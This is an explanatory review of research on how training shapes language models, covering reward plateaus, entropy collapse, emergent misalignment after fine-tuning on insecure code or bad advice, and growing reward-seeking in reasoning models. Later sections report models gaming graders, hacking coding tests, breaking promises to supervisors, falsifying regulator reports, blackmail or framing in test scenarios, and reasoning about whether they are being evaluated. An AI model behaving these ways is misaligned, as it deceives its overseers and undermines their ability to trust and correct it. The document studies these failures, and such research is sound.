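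Sun and colleagues gave the model partial credit by rewarding each program with the share of tests it passed. This gave the model something to learn from, and the share rose for about 100 steps before levelling off. By then, fewer than 0.01% of the programs were fully correct. Passing more tests had become a proxy goal, and pursuing it further did not lead to complete solutions.

Partial credit did work as a warm-up, however. Sun and colleagues took a model trained with partial credit and switched it to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. The success rate then jumped, and the model eventually solved all the test puzzles. At a success rate of 0.1%, the 768 attempts in a training step contain less than one correct program on average, so the model learns little or nothing from most steps on such a plateau.

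Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, but this model was still failing its training examples during the plateau, whereas the networks that learned modular arithmetic had already fitted theirs. A 14-billion-weight model from another family also made the jump on these puzzles. Qwen3-4B-Instruct made a similar jump on a different task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls, where its success rate rose to about 70% near step 200. It then solved 60 to 70% of problems that combined features it had practised only separately, such as a moving box with gravity. It still failed almost completely on starting positions that make a ball repeat the same path forever.

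The warm-up did not work on a harder set of puzzles, where partial credit rose slightly but no program ever passed all the tests. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, depending on the kind of puzzle. Training on puzzles about matching colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of the main set, but training on equally difficult puzzles that treat the colours as binary numbers did not. This suggests that the content of the practice mattered more than its difficulty.

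When Sun and colleagues continued training on the pattern-matching puzzles, the success rate rose abruptly, stayed high for a while, and then collapsed. They recommend stopping early or stabilising the training. The model had occasionally solved these puzzles before training, so its success rate did not start from zero. The collapse differs from the late collapse in the arithmetic networks, which continued to answer their training sums perfectly. Here the model lost the ability to do the training task itself, so the result shows only that performance was high within a limited range of training lengths.

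### Why the reward stays flat and then jumps

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, derive this kind of plateau mathematically for a small transformer trained with REINFORCE. The task is to start from a given state, apply a list of L operations in order, and report the final state. A correct report earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The network can already apply a single operation, but it must learn to look up the right one at each step. Let Δ be the difference between the probability it gives to the correct next state and the probability it gives to an unrelated one. When the network is much likelier to pick the correct operation than another from the list, the expected reward, apart from lucky guesses, is about Δᴸ. The part of the gradient that improves the lookup is proportional to

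Δᴸ(1 − Δ)

At Δ = 0.5 and L = 45, the first factor is about 3 in 100 trillion. Doubling the reward doubles the gradient, which is still practically zero. The formula also explains the jump, because a steady improvement in each step leaves the reward for long problems flat for a long time and then raises it quickly. At Δ = 0.9, the network solves 59% of five-step problems and less than 1% of 45-step problems. At Δ = 0.99, it solves 95% of five-step problems and 64% of 45-step problems.

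Training on short problems can give the network the improvement it needs for long ones, because it looks up operations the same way in both. But as Δ approaches 1, the factor 1 − Δ shrinks the gradient from the short problems. If the next problems are only a few times longer, the network starts earning rewards on them before this happens and progresses smoothly from easy to hard. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, because nobody arranges the problems in order. If the next problems are far longer, the network almost fully masters the short ones before it earns any reward on the long ones, and a long plateau follows.

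They checked this with small networks. Training progressed fairly smoothly on a mixture of problems with 5, 15 and 45 steps, but on a mixture of 5 and 35 steps, the networks earned almost no reward on the long problems throughout training. They also trained two language models to multiply whole numbers, using GRPO and Adam. The smaller model's accuracy passed 90% within 100 training steps when it trained only on three- or four-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when it trained only on five-digit numbers. In mixtures with small gaps between the lengths, the model learned one length after another, but with large gaps, its accuracy on the hardest length stayed at zero.

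In the theory, the length of the plateau is inversely proportional to the learning rate. Since the theory uses plain REINFORCE, doubling the rewards would also halve the plateau. Larger rewards similarly made every switch of the Bayesian learner in the gridworld happen earlier. The variety of the problems matters more, because leaving out a level of difficulty can lengthen the plateau far more than doubling the learning rate or the rewards can shorten it.

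Huang and colleagues also prove that feedback after each step lets the network learn problems so long that a reward for the final answer alone gives almost no gradient. Partial credit in the puzzles works similarly, but it is given for passing tests rather than for steps of reasoning. The theory is also narrower than the puzzles, because it varies only the length of the problems and assumes that the network already has the skill for each step. A model working in an unfamiliar programming language may lack both the individual skills and a way to combine them.

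### How many successes a run needs

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how rare a behaviour can be before reinforcement learning fails to pick it up. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. In a typical game, a key opens a chest 80% of the time. In about one in 20 games, the key never works, but another tool, such as a hammer, does. After the key has failed twice, the other tool is more likely to work.

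The researchers varied how often the player in the training games switched tools at that point, then trained the models with a version of GRPO. When the player switched in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When the player switched in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Training also cut these models' already small probability of switching by a quarter to a half, because the key still earned most of the rewards.

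Whether a run succeeded depended mainly on the expected number of groups with at least one attempt that switched and won, which can be estimated from the model before reinforcement learning begins. When about 10 such groups were expected over the whole run, one run in ten learned the switch. With 35, half did, and with 80, nine in ten did. Changing the learning rate, the optimiser or the size of the model shifted these thresholds, but success still depended mainly on the number of such groups.

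The count explains why larger groups did worse. With 102,400 attempts in groups of 256, a run covers only 400 problems. The hammer works in about 20 of them, so at most about 20 groups can contain a success. Only 1 of 10 runs learned the switch under these conditions, but all 10 did when the same 400 problems were shown eight times each. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned the rare switch that none of the earlier 90 runs had learned. The prediction from the count was 15.1.

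Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch to the alternative tool on none of the nine tested rules, 53 on all nine, and only 19 on some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching to it rose by 93 percentage points. Training had apparently strengthened a general disposition to try something else after the usual tool fails. Such a disposition is closer to goal-like structure than a single memorised move is, because it carries over to untried situations, but the tests involved only familiar kinds of tools and obstacles.

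### Too little randomness and too much

Successful groups depend on the model trying different things, so researchers often monitor the entropy of its predictions for the next word or part of a word. In GRPO training this entropy usually falls steadily, a pattern known as entropy collapse. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists several proposed causes, including repeated use of old answers and premature confidence at a few decisive points in the reasoning. *STARE* (2026) reports that sampling answers at a higher temperature only delays the collapse. Raising this temperature makes the answers more varied but, unlike the α in soft actor-critic, does not add a reward for entropy.

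Wang and colleagues developed a method that holds entropy near a chosen target. It adds a few correct answers to each update, sampled at a high temperature when entropy is below the target and at a low temperature when entropy is above it. Their 7-billion-parameter math model performed best with an intermediate target.

| Entropy target | Average score on seven mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53.00 |
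| 0.50 | 54.84 |
| 0.75 | 53.45 |
| 1.00 | 53.13 |

This resembles the Ant result, but the differences are small. More than half of the gap between the first two targets comes from one 30-problem competition. The scores also measure mathematical ability, so this is another band in performance.

Low entropy is not harmful in itself. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that average entropy may fall because the model has stopped making errors, dropped redundant wording, or lost some of its correct ways of solving problems. Only the last of these reduces what the model can do.

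Rising entropy can be more destructive. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied runs in which the reward suddenly fell by more than half and stayed down. In four combinations of model and dataset, the fall came with a sharp rise in entropy, between about step 160 and step 600. They estimated how each part of an update would change the entropy. When they left out the parts that would raise it most, all four runs stayed stable throughout training. When they also left out the parts that would lower it, the runs collapsed earlier than they had without any filter, in one case at about step 250 instead of step 500.

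These interventions are better evidence of a cause than the correlation alone. However, YSS and colleagues deliberately chose settings prone to collapse, so their results do not show how common collapses are. Sun and colleagues did not report the entropy of their collapsing run, and the cause of its failure is unknown. The run may have failed in the same way, since they let a single update raise a word's probability further than standard GRPO does, and Wang and colleagues found that loosening this limit tends to raise entropy and make training unstable.

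### Sharpening or discovery

Many researchers think that this kind of training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. They usually test this by comparing models on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but that the base models caught up or overtook them when both had many attempts.

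Later results show the same pattern. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-weight model's single-attempt score by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. Wang and colleagues found that GRPO lowered the share of problems a general 7-billion-weight model solved within 1,024 attempts, from 80.0% to 73.3% on one competition and from 73.3% to 63.3% on another. With their entropy control, these shares rose to 86.7% and 76.7%, so at least part of the loss comes from the training recipe rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

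*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved every problem within 64 attempts, and on average nearly a quarter of its individual attempts succeeded. These problems were therefore not a hard test of whether training can teach a model something new.

The puzzles that Sun and colleagues used are a harder test because the model initially solved none of them. Other tasks provide similar evidence. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent scored higher with the better of two attempts than its base model did with the best of sixteen. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a model with a trillion weights, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off while the single-attempt score kept climbing, so new solutions appeared first and sharpening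 followed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a little guidance from a teacher to produce the first successes on problems that the model always failed, and ordinary training could then build on them.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible program some probability, so zero successes in 128 attempts means only that success is rare. A model that solved a puzzle once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly fail all 128, but would succeed about 35 times in the 346,000 attempts of a 450-step run. Plain GRPO made no progress on these puzzles, which suggests that complete solutions were even rarer and that partial credit allowed the model to learn them. The evidence fits a quantitative view better than either side's claim. In this view, reinforcement learning strengthens behaviours that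 succeed often enough during the run, and partial credit, easier problems or longer training can change which behaviours those are.

The same condition probably applies to goals. In CoinRun, levels with the coin in an unusual place can teach an agent to pursue the coin only if the agent sometimes reaches it there. If it almost never does, training will keep rewarding running to the right, just as it kept rewarding the key and made the switch to the hammer rarer.

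## Fine-tuning language models on narrow bad data: when a broad disposition appears

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model already produces occasionally, whereas supervised fine-tuning can teach new behaviour because its data contain the answers to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning can also change behaviour that its data don't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, expressing a wish to take over the world or a willingness to kill people. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to a broad disposition "emergent misalignment".

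### Rates and controls

The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions picked because they gave interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Training on secure code had no such effect. Neither did training on insecure code that the data presented as educational, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Flawed code alone is therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seems to require examples in which an assistant gives bad code to someone who wanted good code.

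Bad data in areas other than code can also cause broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight other areas, from health to car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Training on correct answers did not cause misalignment. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was affected about as much as the ordinary one, so the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation.

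In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared eight models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

### Watching one direction form

Most of these experiments leave the original weights alone and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. If a layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, the smallest kind of adapter changes the output to

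Wx + s(a · x)b

where a and b are lists of numbers that training adjusts and s is a fixed scale. The product a · x measures how well the input matches a, and the adapter adds that much of b to the output. For a layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, W contains 25 million numbers and the adapter only 10,000. All the adapter can do is push the model's internal activity along one direction, b, by varying amounts.

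In 2025, Turner and colleagues showed that one such adapter, applied to a single weight matrix, can cause emergent misalignment. Models with 14 billion weights, trained on their cleaner datasets, could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers were coherent. They also reported that the direction responsible for the misalignment forms within a short window of training steps, which they described as a sharp transition.

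Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for the same transition in a 14-billion-parameter model trained on risky financial advice at a learning rate of 0.00002. At each step they compared the adapter's movement over the previous five steps with its movement over the next five, to see whether its path was straight or turning. The path turned sharply near step 200, but misaligned answers did not become more common then. When they later retrained the model on good advice and then on bad advice again, they found no comparable single turn. The mismatch is not conclusive, because the behaviour scores they cite come from a larger adapter trained at half the learning rate.

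Arnold and Lörch used order parameters to track when behaviour changed. In physics, an order parameter is a number that indicates which state a system is in, such as how far the atoms in a magnet point the same way. For a language model, it could be the average alignment score of its answers at each checkpoint. They found in 2025 that behaviour changes well after the gradient peaks in size. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour, and it deteriorated after style and persona had changed. The gradient's peak is therefore a poor guide to when misalignment begins, much as test accuracy was a poor guide to when the arithmetic circuit formed.

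### The task first, the disposition later

Schreiber and Goldstein provide the most extensive data on timing. They fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They trained every model with two random seeds, and each run took about 40 steps. To measure misalignment, they had the models complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10.

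Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code counterparts with both seeds. Three others did so with one seed. The table lists these seven runs.

| Model | Weights | Last checkpoint without significant misalignment | Coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 671 billion | Step 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 671 billion | Step 8 | 100% |
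| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 235 billion | Step 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 235 billion | Step 12 | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | Step 36 | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | Step 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | Step 32 | 100% |

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the misalignment comes from training beyond the point where the model has learned its task. In five of the seven runs, stopping early would have kept at least 90% of task performance and avoided significant misalignment. But a checkpoint without a significant difference may still be slightly misaligned, and the last step before significant misalignment varied widely, even between two runs of the same model.

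The delay also depends on the data. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task. No early checkpoint had learned 90% of the task with its alignment unchanged. Reckless advice to patients is already close to what the alignment test measures, so the disposition doesn't have to generalize as far to appear there. Insecure code consistently affected only models above 200 billion weights, but the medical advice result shows that this apparent size threshold does not apply to all bad data.

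### Longer training and smaller steps

Schreiber and Goldstein had no access to checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they lowered the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, while the alignment gap between the insecure and secure versions fell from 2.38 points to 0.56. They tried only one reduced rate. Smaller steps may have led the model to a narrower solution, or may have left it less far along the same training trajectory.

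Results in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) favour the second explanation. In most of their combinations of model and dataset, misalignment rose as the training loss fell. They then trained a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice with learning rates that fell smoothly, restarted or went up and down in cycles. A schedule that found a narrow solution would have produced clearly better alignment than another run with the same or higher training loss, but they found no meaningful difference of this kind.

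These results can be reconciled with the late onset that Schreiber and Goldstein found. A model's score for writing insecure code stops rising once it can do so reliably, but its training loss can keep falling as it grows more confident in the exact answers. Misalignment that rises gradually as the loss falls could then appear to start late when compared with the task score.

Attempts to block the effect can also fail when training runs longer. During fine-tuning, *BLOCK-EM* (2026) constrained internal features associated with misalignment. This worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned when training continued for several passes at a constant learning rate of 0.0000375.

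The broad disposition appears and grows as training lengthens, with no observed decline in models that remain coherent. Models show the narrow skill without the broad disposition only in a middle range of training. In reinforcement learning experiments where a grader rewarded bad advice, Wang and colleagues likewise saw misalignment increase during training, but the later checkpoints were also more incoherent. A decline caused by incoherence would not be evidence that the broad disposition is limited to a middle range of training.

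### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

A model could lower its training loss equally well by learning "give bad financial advice" or "give bad advice". According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the narrow and broad solutions in 2026 and found the broad one much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change to the weights lowers the loss a lot, and stable if small disturbances to the weights barely raise the loss.

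The one-direction adapter suggests why the broad solution might have this advantage. Suppose adding b to the model's activity makes its advice worse on any subject. To make only its financial advice bad, training must also find a vector a that matches financial questions and gives a value near zero for everything else. Training only on financial questions doesn't reward that extra precision. Similarly, CoinRun's ordinary levels didn't reward an agent for distinguishing the coin from the end of the level.

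Efficiency also favoured the general rule in modular arithmetic, and stability is related to a low local learning coefficient. In both arithmetic and fine-tuning, training favours the simpler solution, whether or not the designer wants it.

A designer can push a model towards the narrow solution by penalising changes to its answers on other subjects. If the broad solution is more efficient and stable, the model should drift towards it when training on the bad data continues without the penalty. The *BLOCK-EM* result is consistent with this prediction, since misalignment returned even while selected features inside the model were still constrained. But training may have found another internal route to the same behaviour that avoided those features.

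### How the data change the spread

Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad answers in datasets of 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, but for health advice, 25% subtly wrong answers was enough. The share needed therefore depends on the subject. An internal feature linked to misalignment was already more active at 5% bad data, where the tests found no misaligned answers.

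How much misalignment fine-tuning produces depends on the format of the data as well as its content. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that return the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as answers to people asking for help. Across their models and datasets, the code format produced about half as much misalignment as the advice format.

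They also tested whether the effect fades as questions become less like the training data. For each of 822 questions from real users, they measured the distance between the original model's internal activity on that question and its average activity on the training questions. After fine-tuning, the models gave less harmful answers to more distant questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The original models showed almost no such pattern. The correlation is for averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so single answers are harder to predict. Open-endedness may also explain part of the correlation for the advice datasets, because open-ended questions tended to lie closer to those datasets and leave more room for a harmful answer. This concern does not apply to the insecure code data, where open-endedness and distance were not strongly related.

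### Undoing the disposition

Further training can remove emergent misalignment quickly, and more easily than it removes the narrow habit that produced it. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, which almost eliminated misaligned answers. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, but the resulting model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

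Rao and colleagues at first found that about 40 examples of good financial advice realigned their model, and that a second round of bad advice then failed to misalign it. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the second round of bad advice misaligned the model again. A fast reversal may therefore reflect a change in the style of answers more than a change in disposition, though this finding does not show that length explains the recovery of GPT-4o, which used other data.

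### When good training stays narrow

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that whether good behaviour spreads, as bad behaviour does, depends on what the training teaches. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, they used fictional tests in which a model acting on its own could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this in 22% of cases.

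The researchers first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation, totalling about 30 million tokens (words and parts of words). The rate fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on such scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in broader audits that used different situations.

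A much smaller dataset of 3 million tokens did both. In it, users faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave careful advice. The assistant never had to act in a dilemma of its own, so the training data differed considerably from the test. This dataset improved the model as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and the model also did best on overall misaligned behaviour in the broader audits. The result depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers omitted a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its models, the misalignment rate was 19%.

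Making the reinforcement learning data more varied, by adding descriptions of unused software tools and a wider range of instructions, also made test scores improve faster, even though the users' requests stayed the same. Models first trained on documents about Anthropic's principles kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. This is only a mild test of whether the advantage lasts, because the later training rewarded similar behaviour.

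These successes are exceptions. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Emergent misalignment seems to generalise more broadly than safety training partly because a fault causes concern if it appears in only some situations unlike the training data, while safety training has to work in nearly all of them. Researchers call a fault broad when it appears in 6% of answers to unrelated questions, but they count safety training as a failure if it leaves misbehaviour in 15% of cases. A fair comparison would train the same model on equal amounts of good and bad data and measure how quickly each effect weakens as the test questions become less like the training data.

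### A persona or a goal

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to personas. A model learns from its pretraining text to imitate many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character because that character makes the bad answers more likely, and the model then shows the character's other behaviour too.

To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many features, each active on relatively few texts. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o's activity caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity suppressed them. This is causal evidence that something like a "toxic persona" contributes to the behaviour. But models trained on different data misbehaved in different ways,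 and no single feature's effect matched any of these patterns.

Li and colleagues argue against the explanation that fine-tuning gives models a general evil persona. When they instructed the models to act evil before any fine-tuning, the correlation between harmfulness and distance from the training data averaged close to zero, unlike after fine-tuning. But the correlation ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across four models, and in one of them the instruction produced the same pattern as fine-tuning. Their intervention on a model trained on bad medical advice is stronger evidence. Removing the direction associated with that model's own misalignment lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.28%, so the two datasets had not simply strengthened one shared direction.

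*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared answers to a questionnaire about moral values. When the models were told to play eight toxic characters, none of the characters' answers matched those of models trained on insecure code. This suggests that fine-tuning damages the usual assistant character and may not replace it with a recognisable villain.

The evidence that these models have a goal is weaker than the evidence that they have a persona. Most of these tests consist of one question and one scored answer, so they cannot show whether a model steers towards the same outcome from different starting points. A model may say it wants to rule the world without taking any step towards doing so. To test for goal-like structure, researchers could give the fine-tuned model tools and several tasks, then check whether it works towards one outcome in all of them and finds another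 route when the first is blocked.

In the tests by Kutasov and colleagues, the model does act, but its goal comes from the instructions, such as serving a country's interests. Training mainly changed the methods the model would use to pursue that goal. The model also misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so its good conduct partly depended on which character it was playing.

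## Reinforcement learning on reasoning models: growing sensitivity to what the grader rewards

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. They learn much of this skill through reinforcement learning on tasks that a program, called the grader, can score, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. As this training continues, some models increasingly do what they believe the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else.

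### Seeking reward, hacking it and reasoning about it

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Their definition of a grader also includes programs that score tests and monitors that watch models in use. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) study a third phenomenon, metagaming, which is reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task.

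None of these implies the others. An agent in a boat-racing game hacked its reward by circling endlessly to collect points, though it had no concept of a grader. A model can reason at length about how a task is scored and then do what the user asked. A reward-seeker doesn't need to hack if the grader rewards honest work, or to speculate about the scoring if the task description explains it.

A reward-seeker that does honest work behaves just like a model that shares its developers' goals. Moving the coin in some training levels resolved a similar ambiguity in the CoinRun agents. No added training task can do this when the proxy goal is reward itself, because a model that correctly predicts the grader will score well on any task. Højmark and colleagues therefore argue that more varied training data may not remove reward-seeking.

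### Two copies with opposite beliefs

One way to tell the two kinds of model apart is to change what a model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Stating the new belief in the prompt works poorly because capable models suspect a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on invented news articles, textbooks and memos written as if a claim about the grader were true, using about 4,600 documents per claim. The documents describe what graders or people want but never how an AI model behaves, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. Most of the claims are about style in the programming language Python, such as whether to put text in single or double quotes, which doesn't affect how a program runs.

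A single belief is not enough, because a model that learns that the grader likes double quotes may infer that users like them too. Each set of documents therefore gives the opposite preference to a second authority: users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented EU law. A second copy of the model trains on documents with the two preferences swapped. If f is a feature such as double quotes, and R is the share of a copy's programs that have it, the measure is

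gap = R(grader wants f, other authority wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, other authority wants f)

The table works this out for three imaginary models, with users as the other authority.

| Imaginary model | Double quotes when the grader wants them | Double quotes when users want them | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 70% | 40% | +30 points |
| Ignores both | 55% | 55% | 0 |
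| Follows the users | 30% | 75% | −45 points |

For averages over several features, Højmark and colleagues use log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of finding the feature. The first model's odds are 70 to 30 in one copy and 40 to 60 in the other. They differ by a factor of 3.5, so the gap in log-odds is 1.25. If the two copies used double quotes 99% and 95% of the time, the difference would be only 4 percentage points, but the odds would differ by a factor of 5.2 and the gap would be 1.65. Log-odds can therefore show a strong influence even on a habit that is already near its ceiling.

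To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the method identified the right authority for each copy. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to that copy's training, since the original model already favoured the grader, but the documents about the grader might also be more persuasive than the others. Such a bias could distort the size of a gap, but it is less of a problem when comparing checkpoints given the same documents.

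### A gap that grows during training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, taken while reinforcement learning was building its capabilities and before safety training began. Højmark and colleagues made 36 fine-tuned versions of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They then had every version write code in 14 kinds of task.

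On average, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoint, and this growth is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gaps between those other authorities changed less, so the model had not simply become more obedient to any authority it read about. The growth was clear on short exercises but uneven on other tasks. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users more likely shrank than grew.

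They also tested a moral choice in which the model needs a restricted tool to finish a coding task but must first promise a supervisor never to use it. One version learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
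|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so reading that the grader rewards finishing the task had little effect, as we would expect if the model already assumed this. A second test, in which a model can falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. However, these documents described situations similar to the tests, so the results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations than the results on coding style.

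Later checkpoints might also just make better use of the documents, since the late checkpoint mentioned their contents more often in its reasoning. When Højmark and colleagues kept only the answers whose reasoning recalled the documents correctly, the gap still grew, but on ten of the 14 tasks this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers. They also have not compared the grader with an authority closer to programming, such as Python's official style guide, so part of the growth could come from a stronger association between code and grading.

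Training that rewards hacking has a larger effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to hack coding tasks through reinforcement learning. For one style feature on short exercises, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that hacks. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the hacks, so the models had learned something broader than those particular hacks.

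### What the model writes about its graders

Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked the model's chain of thought over the same o3 run. On alignment tests, the share of transcripts in which the model said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run included no alignment tasks. On capability tests, that share stayed at zero. Metagaming, the broader category that includes these remarks, rose on both kinds of test.

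In the test with the regulator's reports, metagaming increased steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the wider trend. The model also did not become significantly better at telling tests from real use when asked directly, so it seems to have become more inclined to think about oversight rather than more able to recognise it. Incentives also mattered: in a test where the model reads that a high score will block its deployment, its remarks about being evaluated increased over training, but they did not increase in a version where a low score would block it.

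In a survey of a model's desire for power, the rate of misaligned actions went up and down with no significant net change, and in many other tests it rose or stayed high. A flat rate is compatible with the growing gap that Højmark and colleagues measured, because the gap measures how much a model's behaviour would change if its beliefs changed, while the rate measures how it behaves given its present beliefs.

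Metagaming grew even though successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training tasks in this part of the run. The chain of thought is an unreliable substitute for the contrastive test. On prompts that Højmark and colleagues designed to provoke reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints they examined reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42%.

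### Misalignment after learned hacking

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack coding tasks from the company's own training then misbehaved in unrelated tests. The misbehaviour included sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. It resembles the emergent misalignment that fine-tuning on insecure code can cause, but here the bad examples are the model's own rewarded attempts.

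Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this result at the UK AI Security Institute with open models and tools. They trained four models on programming problems vulnerable to three known hacks. The models learned about the hacks from the prompt, from synthetic documents or from both. Hacking appeared consistently, but broader misalignment did not. The table lists the four runs in which models learned to hack from documents alone. "Olmo" is a family of open models, and the number after the name is the number of weights in billions.

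| Model | Average misalignment score | Blaming a colleague | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7, first seed | 12.8% | 65% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 7, second seed | 10.0% | 39% | 3.5% |
| Olmo 32, first seed | 6.3% | 25% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 32, second seed | 5.7% | 15% | 2.7% |

Most of the effect comes from one test, in which the model can frame a colleague. Golechha and colleagues also trained models on the same problems with the hacks disabled. The smaller Olmo model still drifted slightly towards misalignment, so hacking can't account for its whole score. In two of the four models, the documents raised the score before any reinforcement learning.

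They also varied the KL penalty, which holds a model close to its starting point. A weaker penalty made the larger Olmo model learn to hack faster. Golechha and colleagues report more misalignment without the penalty, but for the smaller Olmo model the average scores were almost the same, 4.0% without it and 4.3% at the highest setting. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to nearly zero and the model then learned to hack again, more robustly, and they do not know why.

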